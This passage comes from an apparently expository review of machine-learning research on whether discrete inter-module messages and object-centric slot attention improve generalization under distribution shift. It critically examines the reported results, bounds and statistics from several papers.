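Here sᵢ is segment i, eᵢ is the code vector chosen for it, and sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity held fixed in that term. The codebook term, which comes first inside the brackets, moves the code vector towards the segment. The commitment term moves the segment towards the code vector and is weighted by β, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.25. In the example, the squared distances are 0.05 and 0.02, so the codebook term adds 0.035 to the loss and the commitment term adds about 0.009.

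Liu and colleagues added this step to three architectures without changing the rest of each. In transformers and in Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, the modular network from 2019, they discretized the output of attention. In graph networks, which treat each object as a node and pass messages along the links between nodes, they discretized the sum of the messages arriving at a node. In all three, the code therefore describes the combined messages a module receives, not the message any one module sent.

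### What the two bounds cover

Liu and colleagues also prove two bounds on how far results on the training data can differ from results on new data. Each bound applies to the share of the average loss, or of any other measured quantity, that comes from one possible message (or, for continuous messages, from one small region of possible messages). With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

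with discrete messages: α √( (G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

with continuous messages: α √( (m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ) + ς R / √n

where n is the number of training examples and α is the largest size the measured quantity can have. R is the largest length of a message vector, and ς reflects how sharply the measured quantity changes when the message changes slightly. The term with ς is the cost of noise. It disappears for discrete messages because every vector that maps to the same code has the same effect on the receiver.

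Their example of a discrete message is the sentence "John owns a car", with G = 15 and L = 30, which matches 15 characters from an alphabet of about 30, so G ln L is about 51. For the continuous message, they take m to be around 100,000. With 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the discrete bound is 0.017α. The continuous bound is about 2.5α even without the noise term, which makes it useless because the difference can never exceed 2α.

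The example exaggerates the advantage, because messages in the paper's graph networks have only 512 numbers. At that size the continuous bound is about 0.16α plus the noise term, still roughly ten times the discrete one. A more serious limitation is that a model's total loss adds up the contributions of all possible messages. The paper's bound for the total contains L^G in place of G ln L. Here L^G is 30¹⁵, or about 1.4 × 10²², far more than the number of examples in any dataset. The corresponding bound for continuous messages is even worse, so the theory favours discrete messages but guarantees little about either kind.

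Both theorems also assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so they cover only new data of the same kind as the training data. Claims about distribution shift therefore depend on the experiments.

### Tests on changed data

In the grid-world tests, graph networks predicted where pushed objects would move when a wall or another object might block them. Liu and colleagues trained on scenes with five objects and tested on scenes with three or two. Discrete messages improved the predictions by a statistically significant margin, and the improvement held across a wide range of G and L.

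The experiments only reduced the number of objects, because more than five would leave too little room on the grid for them to move. The result may also have a simpler explanation than a shared language. Each node receives a sum over the other objects, so removing objects changes the typical size of that sum, and replacing it with the nearest code vector may correct the change. A control with averaged instead of summed messages would have tested this.

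In other tests, discrete messages helped graph networks predict the motion of three balls that were smaller than those in training. They also helped the modular network add up a sequence of numbers followed by 1,000 blank steps, after training with 500 blank steps. On handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, the gain was moderate and appeared mainly at image sizes far from the training size.

Liu and colleagues validated their networks on other shifts of the same kind, such as four objects or a gap of 200. A deployed system might lack this help, although the stability across settings suggests that tuning isn't the main reason for the gains.

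In the Atari tests, graph networks predicted the next state of a game. The test data came from a different version of the game and a different starting point. The scores below are averages, and higher is better.

| Game | Continuous messages | Discrete messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.0002 |
| Bank Heist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.00002 |
| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.066 |
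| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| Double Dunk | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.044 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.052 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.0004 |
| Space Invaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.0096 |

Liu and colleagues count the results in six games as significant and call the other two marginally significant. Only five of the p-values are below 0.05, and Boxing's 0.69 isn't marginal. Holm's method, a standard correction for running several tests at once, leaves four significant results. But the score rose in all eight games, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if discrete messages made no difference.

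Discrete messages also improved accuracy on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about coloured shapes that the workspace researchers used too. With eight segments, a transformer's accuracy rose from 76.00% to 88.00% on questions about two shapes and from 57.25% to 62.67% on questions about three. It rose by only one point on questions about a single shape, which need little communication. With a single segment, average accuracy on the two-shape questions was 80.50%, with a spread of 7.53 points between runs. The test images resemble the training images, so these results don't measure robustness.

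Liu and colleagues chose and designed their out-of-distribution tasks so that communication between components mattered, its content could be described in discrete terms, and that content changed between training and testing. "Blocked on the left" is easier to describe in discrete terms than the exact speed of a ball. The results are therefore good evidence that discrete messages can help when the content is already close to discrete, but weak evidence that they help with other content.

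The ablations suggest that where the codebook is placed matters. On the adding task, discretizing the modular network's inputs or state updates worked better than no discretization, but much worse than discretizing the communication. Some of the benefit may therefore come from discretization in general. In the graph networks, discretizing each link's state before the sum gave significantly worse results, which varied widely between runs. This fits both the idea that modules need a common format for what they receive and the simpler explanation about the size of the sum.

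### Letting the network choose the capacity

A fixed codebook gives messages the same capacity whether the scene is simple or crowded. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a pool of N quantizers, each with its own number of segments G_t and codebook size L_t. Each quantizer has a learned key, and the network uses attention to pick one quantizer for each message.

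A penalty proportional to G_t ln L_t, where G_t is the number of segments and L_t is the number of code vectors, discourages wide channels. G_t ln L_t is 2.8 for one segment with 16 code vectors and 22.2 for four segments with 256. In a hierarchical version, the quantizers work in sequence, from the most segments to the fewest, and the network selects the output of one of them.

The bound for this design replaces the fixed capacity with an average over the quantizers that the network uses, but it adds a term that grows with N. For nine quantizers, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this term is about 0.014α, nearly as large as the whole discrete bound in the earlier example. A larger pool is therefore not always better, even in theory.

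The researchers tested the method on the grid world and seven of the Atari games.

| Task | Continuous | Fixed codebook | Adaptive | Adaptive, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
| Bank Heist | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.630 | 0.580 |
| Boxing | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
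| Pong | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| Grid world | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.692 |
| Space Invaders | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.232 |

Liu and colleagues report that the adaptive method beat the fixed codebook on seven of eight tasks. That count depends on taking the better of the two adaptive versions for each task, since each version alone won on six. On Ms. Pac-Man, both versions scored well under half as much as the fixed codebook.

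The table also weakens the earlier case for a fixed codebook, which did worse than continuous messages on three tasks, including Bank Heist, the task with the smallest p-value in the 2021 paper. This suggests that the gain depends on details of the setup, though it isn't an exact replication, because the absolute scores differ a lot between the two papers.

Adding a continuous option to the pool improved performance on some tasks, so full discretization isn't always best. The networks tended to use less capacity on tasks where they performed badly. The researchers suggest that hard tasks may need stronger regularization, or that training may have led the networks to use too little capacity.

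They also tried the method on messages between separate agents that had to cooperate. Both adaptive versions beat the fixed codebook in one environment, but only the hierarchical version did in the other. However, the fixed codebook allowed one symbol out of 16, or 4 bits, while the adaptive method could use up to four symbols out of 256, or 32 bits. Its advantage may come from the extra capacity rather than adapting.

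### Referential games, where discrete messages did worse

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023). The researchers connected seven existing vision networks through a referential game, in which a sender network sees a target image and sends a message, and a receiver uses the message to pick the target out of a set of images. They froze the vision networks and trained only small layers that wrote and read the messages. The receiver chose from 64 images, so chance accuracy was 1.6%.

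The continuous message had 16 numbers, and the discrete message was one of 256 symbols. The researchers trained the discrete version with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the hard choice of a symbol with a soft, noisy one so that gradients can pass. The unseen classes, such as trees and human professions, did not appear when the networks learned to communicate. The table gives accuracy in percent.

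| Sender and receiver | Continuous, familiar classes | Discrete, familiar classes | Continuous, unseen classes | Discrete, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vision network | 99.3 | 78.2 | 90.5 | 43.2 |
| Different vision networks | 95.3 | 71.1 | 62.9 | 29.1 |
| All seven trained together | 96.8 | 62.4 | 72.2 | 25.8 |

With the same vision network on both sides, the continuous channel kept 91% of its accuracy on unseen classes and the discrete one kept 55%. If discreteness helped networks generalize, the discrete channel should have lost less accuracy than the continuous one, even from a lower starting point.

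Making the continuous messages smaller didn't help either. Messages of 64 numbers did better on unseen classes than messages of 16 when sender and receiver trained as a pair, and the two sizes did equally well when all seven networks trained together. Mahaut and colleagues had expected the smaller messages to generalize better.

The continuous messages were sensitive to noise, which is the weakness the codebook is meant to remove. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to them reduced accuracy by 22%. The researchers did not report the same test for the discrete channel, so it is unclear whether discrete messages would have been less accurate but more tolerant of internal noise.

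### What could reconcile the results

Capacity explains part of the conflict. When a sender has only 256 symbols, at least one of the 63 wrong images will often share the target's symbol, and the receiver then has to guess. Even with perfect training and all symbols used equally often, accuracy could reach only about 89%, which accounts for roughly half of the gap between 99.3% and 78.2%. With 8,192 symbols, the ceiling rises above 99%. Capacity can't be the main problem there, because accuracy still reached only 78.5%, and 35.2% on unseen classes, when all seven networks trained together.

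Mahaut and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the difficulty of training through a discrete channel. A second training method, which learns by trial and error from rewards, did far worse than the Gumbel-softmax and stayed close to chance. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) reports a similar problem among cooperating agents, where treating messages as discrete actions is inefficient and often leads to worse policies. Liu and colleagues also found that their nearest-vector method beat the Gumbel-softmax on the adding task, so part of the disagreement between the two sides comes from testing different training methods. Training can't explain everything, though, because Mahaut and colleagues also tried nearly discrete messages that allow ordinary gradients, and these did worse than continuous ones.

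*Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that a better discrete channel can close the accuracy gap with continuous messages. Its method rounds each number in a message to one of a few levels, so one message carries many symbols. In referential games, this beat the Gumbel-softmax by a wide margin and often came close to continuous messages, but it showed no advantage over them. Even two levels were nearly enough if the message was long.

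However, rounding has to suit the messages. When Mahaut and colleagues rounded each number in the continuous messages of their trained networks to 0 or 1, accuracy fell almost to chance. A message of 64 zeros and ones can carry more than enough information, so the networks had probably learned to rely on small differences that rounding erased.

The tasks also differ. In the grid world, the same few relations recur among different objects, so a symbol learned in one scene is useful in others. A referential game rewards any code that distinguishes the training images, and that code may have no suitable symbol for a new kind of object.

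### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) tests both kinds of task with discrete messages. In the main task, senders watched videos of a ball on a ramp, and a receiver had to judge which of two balls was bouncier and which had more friction. The test used combinations of the two properties that were absent from training. With messages of one symbol from a set of 25, accuracy was 71.2%. With messages of two symbols, each from a set of 5, there were still 25 possible messages, but accuracy was 79.3% in the runs where each symbol came to stand for one property and 75.9% in the others. Dividing a message into parts therefore improved accuracy at equal capacity, which supports using several segments.

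In the referential game, the receiver trained on 80 categories of photographs and then had to pick the right one of five candidates from 20 new categories. It was right only 27.5% of the time, against 20% by chance. Matching the vision network's raw features, with no message, scored 50.2%. On the same photographs and features, messages worked well for a task about comparing two visual properties, with 75.9% accuracy. This supports the explanation that the task determines whether a discrete code generalizes.

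Kaszyński also compared discrete and continuous messages on videos of colliding spheres. Accuracy on new combinations was similar. The discrete messages separated the properties somewhat more cleanly, with a selectivity score of 0.807 against 0.722, which made them easier to interpret. They also made training more dependable, as none of 20 runs collapsed, compared with 5 of 20 for continuous messages. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

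In *Domain Generalization via Discrete Codebook Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested discretization under natural changes of appearance. They discretized the features inside a single image classifier with a codebook of 256 vectors, so they did not test communication between modules. They trained on three of the four styles in a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested on the fourth. The codebook raised average accuracy from 81.71% to 84.48%. They selected models using only data from the training styles, which makes this a fairer test of shift than most.

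Long and colleagues also prove a theorem that, unlike the 2021 bounds, compares two distributions. It shows that replacing every feature with the centre of its cell in a fixed grid can't increase the measured distance between them. For example, if a feature is 0.2 in photographs and 0.8 in sketches, and one cell runs from 0 to 1, both values become 0.5 and the difference disappears. But the same step would erase a difference between cats and dogs that fell within one cell. A codebook with a single entry would remove every gap between styles and make the classifier useless, so the theorem can't guarantee better accuracy.

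Kaszyński ran a harder test of discrete messages under shift by reusing trained senders, without further training, on a different dataset of collisions. A fixed vocabulary ensures that the receiver gets only symbols it has seen before, but six of the eight symbols in the messages stopped varying from scene to scene, so they no longer carried any information about the scene. A predictor using the messages was right 67.6% of the time, against 50% by chance.

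## The view that scenes should be split into object slots

Object slots limit the number of vectors, whereas discrete messages limit what each vector can contain. Slots aim to give each object in a scene its own vector. Given an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, an ordinary network may spread information about both over the same numbers, so a change to the cube can also alter how the network represents the sphere. With a separate vector for each object, later layers can process the sphere the same way whatever is next to it. Proponents therefore expect slots to help when familiar objects appear in new arrangements, and when one object looks unlike anything in the training data.

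### How slot attention works

Most current designs build on a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small region. Slot attention then compresses the grid into a few slots:

1. The method draws a random starting value for each slot from a bell curve whose mean and spread it has learned. All the slots share the same curve.
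2. Each slot produces a query, and each feature vector produces a key and a value. The method computes a matching score m_ij for feature i and slot j, then applies a softmax over the slots:

   a_ij = exp(m_ij) / Σₗ exp(m_il)

3. Each slot takes a weighted mean of the values vᵢ, using its shares of the features as weights:

   u_j = Σᵢ a_ij vᵢ / Σᵢ a_ij

4. A gated recurrent unit, a small recurrent network, combines u_j with the slot's previous value to produce the new one.

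Steps 2 to 4 repeat, three times during training.

The slots compete because the softmax is taken across them, so each feature's shares add up to 1. In a shared workspace, the softmax is taken across the modules instead, so two memory slots can take in the same message. If a feature scores 2 with slot A and 1 with slot B, A gets a share of 0.73 and B gets 0.27. If B's score rises to 3, A's share falls to 0.27, even though A's score is still 2. If A's shares of three features are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27, step 3 divides them by their sum, so A's new content is a mixture of the three values with weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Over several rounds, a slot with a slight lead on a region tends to take over more of it.

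The slots start from random values because they all use the same learned weights, so two slots with the same starting value would stay identical. Drawing the starting values from a shared distribution also lets an engineer add slots after training, which is impossible if each slot has its own learned starting value.

The training task pushes the network to separate objects, though none of these steps refers to them. In the version without labels, a decoder turns each slot into its own small picture and a mask that determines where the picture shows. The network learns to make the combined pictures reproduce the original image. A slot that holds one compact object is easier to decode than one that holds halves of two, so the slots usually come to represent objects. But Locatello and colleagues warn that the method itself does not distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by region.

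On CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes, the method reached an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 98.8% for grouping the objects' pixels. Replacing slot attention with ordinary layers lowered the score to 60.4%. Removing the learned parts, which leaves a version of soft k-means clustering, lowered it to 75.5%. Performance also dropped significantly when the softmax ran over the features instead of the slots, so the method depends on competition between slots.

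The first test of generalization varied the number of objects. Locatello and colleagues trained the network on scenes with up to six objects and seven slots, then tested it on scenes with up to ten objects and eleven slots. It still separated the objects well, and extra rounds of attention at test time helped most in the crowded scenes. But on a dataset of Tetris-like blocks, one of five training runs failed, cutting the images into stripes, and the reported score of 99.5% excludes that run.

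### Why slots should help, and where the argument stops

Suppose every slot holds exactly one object and the same later layers process every slot. A scene with a familiar cube next to a familiar ball is easy even if the two never appeared together in training, because each slot resembles those seen in training. If one object has a strange new texture, its slot may be useless, but the others should stay the same. A new object can affect the other slots only by competing with them for features, which ends once it has its own slot.

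The argument is weaker for new combinations of properties within one object. A network trained on red cubes and blue spheres has never had a blue cube in any slot. Slot attention separates objects but doesn't separate an object's colour from its shape, so the design doesn't ensure that later layers will process a blue cube's vector correctly.

Both parts of the argument also assume that each object gets its own slot. Researchers call this binding, and most of the failures below involve it.

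### A change in one object and a change in the whole image

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues ran the first broad controlled test of these expectations in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021). They compared four slot-based networks, including slot attention, with two variational autoencoders, which describe the whole image with a single vector. They trained each slot network ten times and each autoencoder five times on each of five datasets of simple synthetic scenes, for a total of 250 models. They then froze each model and trained a small predictor to recover the objects' properties, such as shape, colour and position, from its vectors.

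In one group of tests, a single object was given a random new colour, a texture from Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or a shape absent from training. The slot networks still separated the objects about as well as before, except for a moderate drop in some cases with the new texture. As the argument implies, predictions about the changed object often became much worse, while predictions about the other objects were largely unaffected.

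The other group of changes affected the whole image. Covering part of the scene with a grey square or adding more objects had little effect on object separation, but cropping and enlarging the image often made separation much worse. Property predictions generally got worse under these changes.

Dittadi and colleagues also retrained the predictors on the changed images while keeping the slot networks frozen. This barely helped after changes to a single object and only slightly after changes to the whole image. The damage was therefore in the slots themselves, and adjusting the layers that read them could not repair it.

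The comparison with ordinary autoencoders is less informative because they often did little better than a constant guess that ignored the image. The researchers therefore could not tell whether a change in one object spread to the others. The study is good evidence that slots keep the damage from one strange object from spreading, but weak evidence that they do so better than a strong network without slots.

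The benefit also depends on the task. In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents to move towards a target among other shapes. When the target was the odd one out, most agents with pretrained slots nearly matched an agent that received the true list of objects, while agents that read fixed image regions failed. When the target was always the same blue square, several networks without slots did about as well as those with slots. Agents with slots coped with new numbers of objects, but every successful agent did much worse at finding the odd one out when the colours were new. The results with slots also depended on the network that processed them. When simple layers replaced the transformer that compared the slots, success fell from 97.9% to 23.8%.

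### New combinations of familiar properties

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested the blue-cube problem directly in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They generated images in three synthetic worlds and reserved some combinations of properties for testing. In CLEVRTex, where shape, size and material define 192 kinds of object, they held out 20% of the kinds. The easy training set contained the other 80% of the kinds, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%. A transformer then answered questions about scenes made up entirely of the held-out kinds.

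The images first went through DINOv2, a widely used vision network pretrained without labels, which represents each image as 256 vectors. The slot version used slot attention to compress these into seven. A third version, included as a control for size, also had seven vectors but produced them with ordinary attention. The table gives percent accuracy on new combinations in CLEVRTex.

| Question-answering transformer | Image vectors | Easy | Medium | Hard |
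|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 256 from DINOv2 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 layers | 7 from ordinary attention | 68.3 | 54.0 | 47.7 |
| 2 layers | 7 slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | 256 from DINOv2 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 5 layers | 7 from ordinary attention | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| 5 layers | 7 slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots scored up to 12.3 points higher than the full set of DINOv2 vectors with the small transformer, but most of that advantage disappeared with the larger one. CLEVRTex was also the most favourable of the three worlds for slots. Averaged over all three worlds and difficulties, slots were 3.5 points ahead with the small transformer and 0.7 points behind with the large one.

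Slots do better in the comparison at equal size, where they beat seven vectors from ordinary attention by an average of 4.9 points with the small transformer and 1.5 with the large one. Part of that lead may come from extra training, because the slot layer had learned to reconstruct features of each dataset's images before the training on questions began. Even so, the result suggests that slots are a good way to compress an image, and that a large enough transformer can do without the compression.

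Kapl and colleagues also tested a transformer that received the true properties of every object, equivalent to perfect slots. After training on the easy set, it answered almost all questions about new combinations, but after training on the hard set, it struggled to reach 80%. Better matching of properties to objects can't fix this failure, because the transformer itself fails to generalize from so few training combinations.

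Slots had a clearer advantage when data or computation was limited. In one of the other worlds, the full DINOv2 vectors outperformed slots only with the larger transformer and all 40,000 training images. In another, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much computation as slots to match their best accuracy on the easy set, and finished 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much.

### Robot arms under new textures, lighting and clutter

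Robots are a harder test because a mistake in perception leads to a wrong movement, which changes what the robot sees next. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) tested a slot method in simulation, with heavily randomized scenes, in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* They found that it helped in complex scenes where networks without slots tended to fail. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that added modern vision networks and a real robot. It compared three kinds of image description. Global features summarize the image in one vector, dense features use one vector per region, and slots use one per object.

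They froze each vision network and trained the same kind of transformer on its output to imitate expert demonstrations. The simulated tests used MetaWorld, a set of tabletop tasks, with three training runs and 50 attempts per task. The real-world tests used a Franka robot arm on four tasks, such as putting cans into a bin, with 50 demonstrations for each task and 12 attempts per task and condition. The table gives success rates in percent under conditions absent from the demonstrations. Distractors are extra objects irrelevant to the task.

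| Image description | Simulated: distractors | Simulated: textures | Simulated: lighting | Real: distractors | Real: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1 (global) | 6 | 0 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 (dense) | 4 | 0 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Theia (dense) | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| DINOv2 (dense) | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Slots, trained on photographs | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| Slots, trained on robot videos | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

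The closest comparison is between DINOv2 and the slots trained on photographs, because those slots compress DINOv2's output from 196 vectors to ten. In simulation, the slots scored 21 points higher than DINOv2 under new textures and 19 higher under new lighting, but 18 lower with distractors. The comparison isn't perfect, because the slot layer had its own training on photographs. It also passes information from one video frame to the next, which may make the representation more stable whether or not the slots stand for objects.

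On the real robot, slots also did better with distractors, by 21 points. Each real-robot figure covers 48 attempts, so the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, not counting variation between training runs. The gain is probably real, but it is unclear why distractors hurt slots only in simulation. The real-world scenes were less crowded, which may explain this. The slots were still far from reliable. The network trained on photographs succeeded in 48% of attempts under familiar conditions and 28% under the new ones.

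Training the slots on robot videos raised success with simulated distractors from 21% to 46% but lowered it under new textures and lighting, so the training data matter as well as the slot structure. In simulation, the slots' average advantage over the best dense features, Theia's, was also small, because Theia did well enough with distractors to nearly make up for its weaker results under the other changes.

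### When slots merge or split

To find out why distractors caused so much trouble, Chapin and colleagues looked at which parts of the image each slot attended to. The slots for the background and most of the robot arm stayed much the same, but those for the gripper and the target object began to include features from the distractors, which the researchers call slot merging. A merged slot gives the policy a mix of the object it should grasp and one it should ignore.

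If merging comes from a shortage of slots, more slots should reduce it. Chapin and colleagues froze the network trained on robot videos, ran it with between 4 and 20 slots, and trained a new policy for each setting. When distractors were present, the success rate was 34% with four slots, 46% with ten (the number in the main test) and 60% with 20. But without distractors, it fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with 20. The researchers suggest that spare slots split a single object into parts, and that the policy struggles to pick out the relevant vectors from a larger set.

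With 20 slots, clutter therefore causes almost no drop in performance, but only because performance is already lower on clean scenes. Averaged over clean and cluttered scenes, ten and 20 slots both score roughly 61%. As with the shared workspace in the bouncing-balls task, a designer has to choose the number of slots without knowing how crowded the scenes will be.

*Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (Zhao, Kannala and colleagues, 2025) addresses the splitting of one object across several slots. When a scene has fewer objects than slots, the spare slots compete for pieces of the same object. Earlier methods removed the spare slots at the end, after they had distorted the others. The new method merges similar slots, discards the surplus and then runs another round of attention with those that remain. This can reduce splitting, but it does not help when a scene has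 more objects than slots.

Their results also show that binding is much less accurate in photographs than in toy scenes. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the new method's ARI for foreground objects was 42.7%, the best of the six methods compared. Slot attention scored 98.8% on simple CLEVR scenes in 2020. Arguments that assume one object per slot therefore apply only loosely to ordinary photographs.

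### World models with better and worse slots

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, so that a planner can try out actions before taking them. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, used world models to test whether better binding leads to better decisions. In their main task, PushT, a round agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position. In each of 30 rounds, the planner tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and samples new sequences around them.

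The researchers kept the design of the prediction network and the planner fixed and varied only the slots. They saved the slot network, SlotContrast, at several stages of training and trained a world model on each version. Planning success rose with slot quality. It had a correlation of 0.96 with foreground ARI and 0.94 with a measure of how well the slots' masks overlap the objects. The gains levelled off once the slots were good.

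This is the most direct evidence that binding matters, but it doesn't separate binding from other improvements during training. As a slot network trains, it probably also describes each object's position and angle more accurately, which alone would help a planner. Results from another slot network, VideoSAUR, make planning look less dependent on binding. VideoSAUR visibly broke objects up and mixed them with the background, yet planning with its slots succeeded 74.7% of the time, against 84.7% for SlotContrast and 2% for random actions. Each figure covers 150 attempts, so the difference between the two networks is about two standard errors.

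Extra information could also make up for poor slots. When the researchers gave the VideoSAUR model the agent's own position and trained it to predict hidden slots from the visible ones, its success rate rose to 85.3%. The same additions did not help SlotContrast. Hiding slots without providing the position made both models worse, and SlotContrast's success rate fell to 34% when two slots were hidden.

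In the tests under shift, Nazirjonov and colleagues compared the SlotContrast model with two world models that don't use slots. DINO-WM predicts DINOv2's vectors for each image region. LeWM learns a single vector for the whole image from the task data alone. The researchers changed one factor at a time without retraining the models.

Changing the colours of objects in PushT hurt the slot model least, hurt DINO-WM moderately and made LeWM's performance collapse. A new background colour was difficult for all three. All three failed when the agent or the block had a new shape, because a differently shaped block also moves differently when pushed. The slots may still have separated the objects correctly, but the prediction network had learned physics that didn't fit the new shapes.

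In a second task, where a simulated arm moves a cube, the slot model and DINO-WM both succeeded about as often as normal when the cube, arm, floor, camera angle or lighting changed. New floor colours and camera angles brought LeWM's success rate close to the 48% that random actions achieve. That high random score leaves less room for models to differ, so this task is the weaker test. DINO-WM's similar results suggest that much of the robustness comes from pretrained features rather than slots. The slot model's small lead in PushT is also hard to interpret, because its features came from DINOv3, a newer network than the one DINO-WM used.

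### Judging slots by question answering

Most of these tests use synthetic scenes or a few objects on a table. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, tested slots on a wider range of images by connecting eight slot networks, including a new one of their own, to a language model. They first trained a small connector to translate the slots into a form the language model could use, then trained the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. Each combined system then answered questions from many benchmarks without further training.

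The main reference was DINOv2, which used 196 vectors per image, while the slot networks used seven. Another system received random noise instead of the image, to measure how much the language model could guess. The table compares both with DINOSAURv2, a slot network built on DINOv2. The first three number columns give accuracy in percent with Qwen2-7B as the language model. The last two, calculated from the published scores, show how much of DINOv2's gain over the noise system was kept by DINOSAURv2, with Qwen2-7B and with the smaller Phi-2.

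| Benchmark | Noise | 7 slots | 196 vectors | Gain kept, Qwen2 | Gain kept, Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2: ordinary questions | 45.8 | 66.2 | 74.9 | 70% | 72% |
| OOD-CV: unusual textures and backgrounds | 51.0 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 77% | 42% |
| SugarCrepe: captions with swapped or added details | 53.3 | 78.2 | 88.1 | 72% | 81% |
| NaturalBench: paired images and questions that defeat guessing | 0.5 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 60% | 37% |

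The OOD-CV scores are weak evidence that slots make a system more robust. Singh and colleagues regard them as a sign of robustness because most slot networks came close to DINOv2 with far fewer vectors, but guessing also comes within eight points of DINOv2 on that benchmark. If slots made the system more robust, they should keep more of DINOv2's gain over guessing on unusual images than on ordinary ones. They kept slightly more with Qwen2 and much less with Phi-2.

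Slot networks also did unexpectedly poorly on tests of composition. Every one did worse than DINOv2 on SugarCrepe, where the system must choose between a correct caption and an incorrect one. The incorrect caption may, for example, swap the attributes of two objects, a confusion slots are meant to prevent. The gap was also large on NaturalBench, which requires the system to match attributes and relations to the right objects. The study has no control that compresses DINOv2 to seven vectors without slots, so these losses may come from the small number of vectors rather than from dividing the scene into objects.

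Singh and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came from the right slots. They used gradients to estimate each slot's influence on the answer, then measured how much the masks of the most influential slots overlapped the objects needed to answer the question. With Qwen2, DINOSAURv2 answered 68.5% of these questions correctly, but its combined score for answering correctly and using the right slots was 12.4%. Wrong answers score zero, so the overlap averaged about 18% among correct answers. Gradients are an imperfect measure of influence, but an overlap this low suggests that the system often used information about an object from outside that object's slot.

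### How much depends on binding

The two most recent studies seem to give conflicting results on binding. In the world models, better object separation correlated almost perfectly with better planning. In question answering, Singh and colleagues compared four networks and found a rank correlation of −0.2 between separation and accuracy. The network that separated objects best, FT-DINOSAUR, answered 61.0% of ordinary questions correctly with Phi-2, compared with 63.8% for DINOSAURv2. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, and FT-DINOSAUR's DINOv2 encoder had also been fine-tuned on a relatively small dataset, which may have made its features less generally useful.

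The tasks also use slots differently. The SlotContrast planner compares each predicted slot with the same slot in the goal image, so a slot that drifts from the block to the background spoils the comparison. A language model processes all the slots together and can combine information about an object from several of them. Binding should therefore matter more when a later step treats each slot as one object than when a powerful model can combine the slots. The small and large transformers in the study by Kapl and colleagues fit this explanation, since the large one gained little from having objects separated in advance.

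The evidence that slots help is strongest for changes in surface appearance, such as new textures, lighting and object colours, in scenes with few objects. Slots also handle new numbers of objects well if there are enough slots. For new combinations of properties, they help mainly when the network that reads the slots is small or the training data are limited. The evidence gives little reason to expect slots to help with cropped images or with new shapes that behave differently. In cluttered scenes they can do harm, because an unfamiliar object may end up in the same slot as the object that matters. A designer who chooses slots for robustness would need to test whether they keep objects separate in scenes as crowded as those the system will process, since slots that separate objects well in the training images may still merge them later.

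## The view that structure alone is not enough

Sceptics accept that networks with modules or slots sometimes do better under changed conditions, but doubt that the structure is the reason. A modular network may be easier to train, and a slot network's results may come from the pretrained vision network it is built on. Extra labels or more careful tuning of the favoured design could also produce the improvement. The structural explanation also fails if the trained modules don't divide the work as intended, as happened when one of He and Wu's modules learned the whole task.

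The criticism comes partly from inside the field. Bengio, who worked on the 2019 network of competing modules, also co-wrote *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022), which tested how well modules divide the work after training. Nobody knows the correct division for photographs or text, so the researchers generated data from rules they had chosen themselves.

### Four networks and a known set of rules

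In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. The correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

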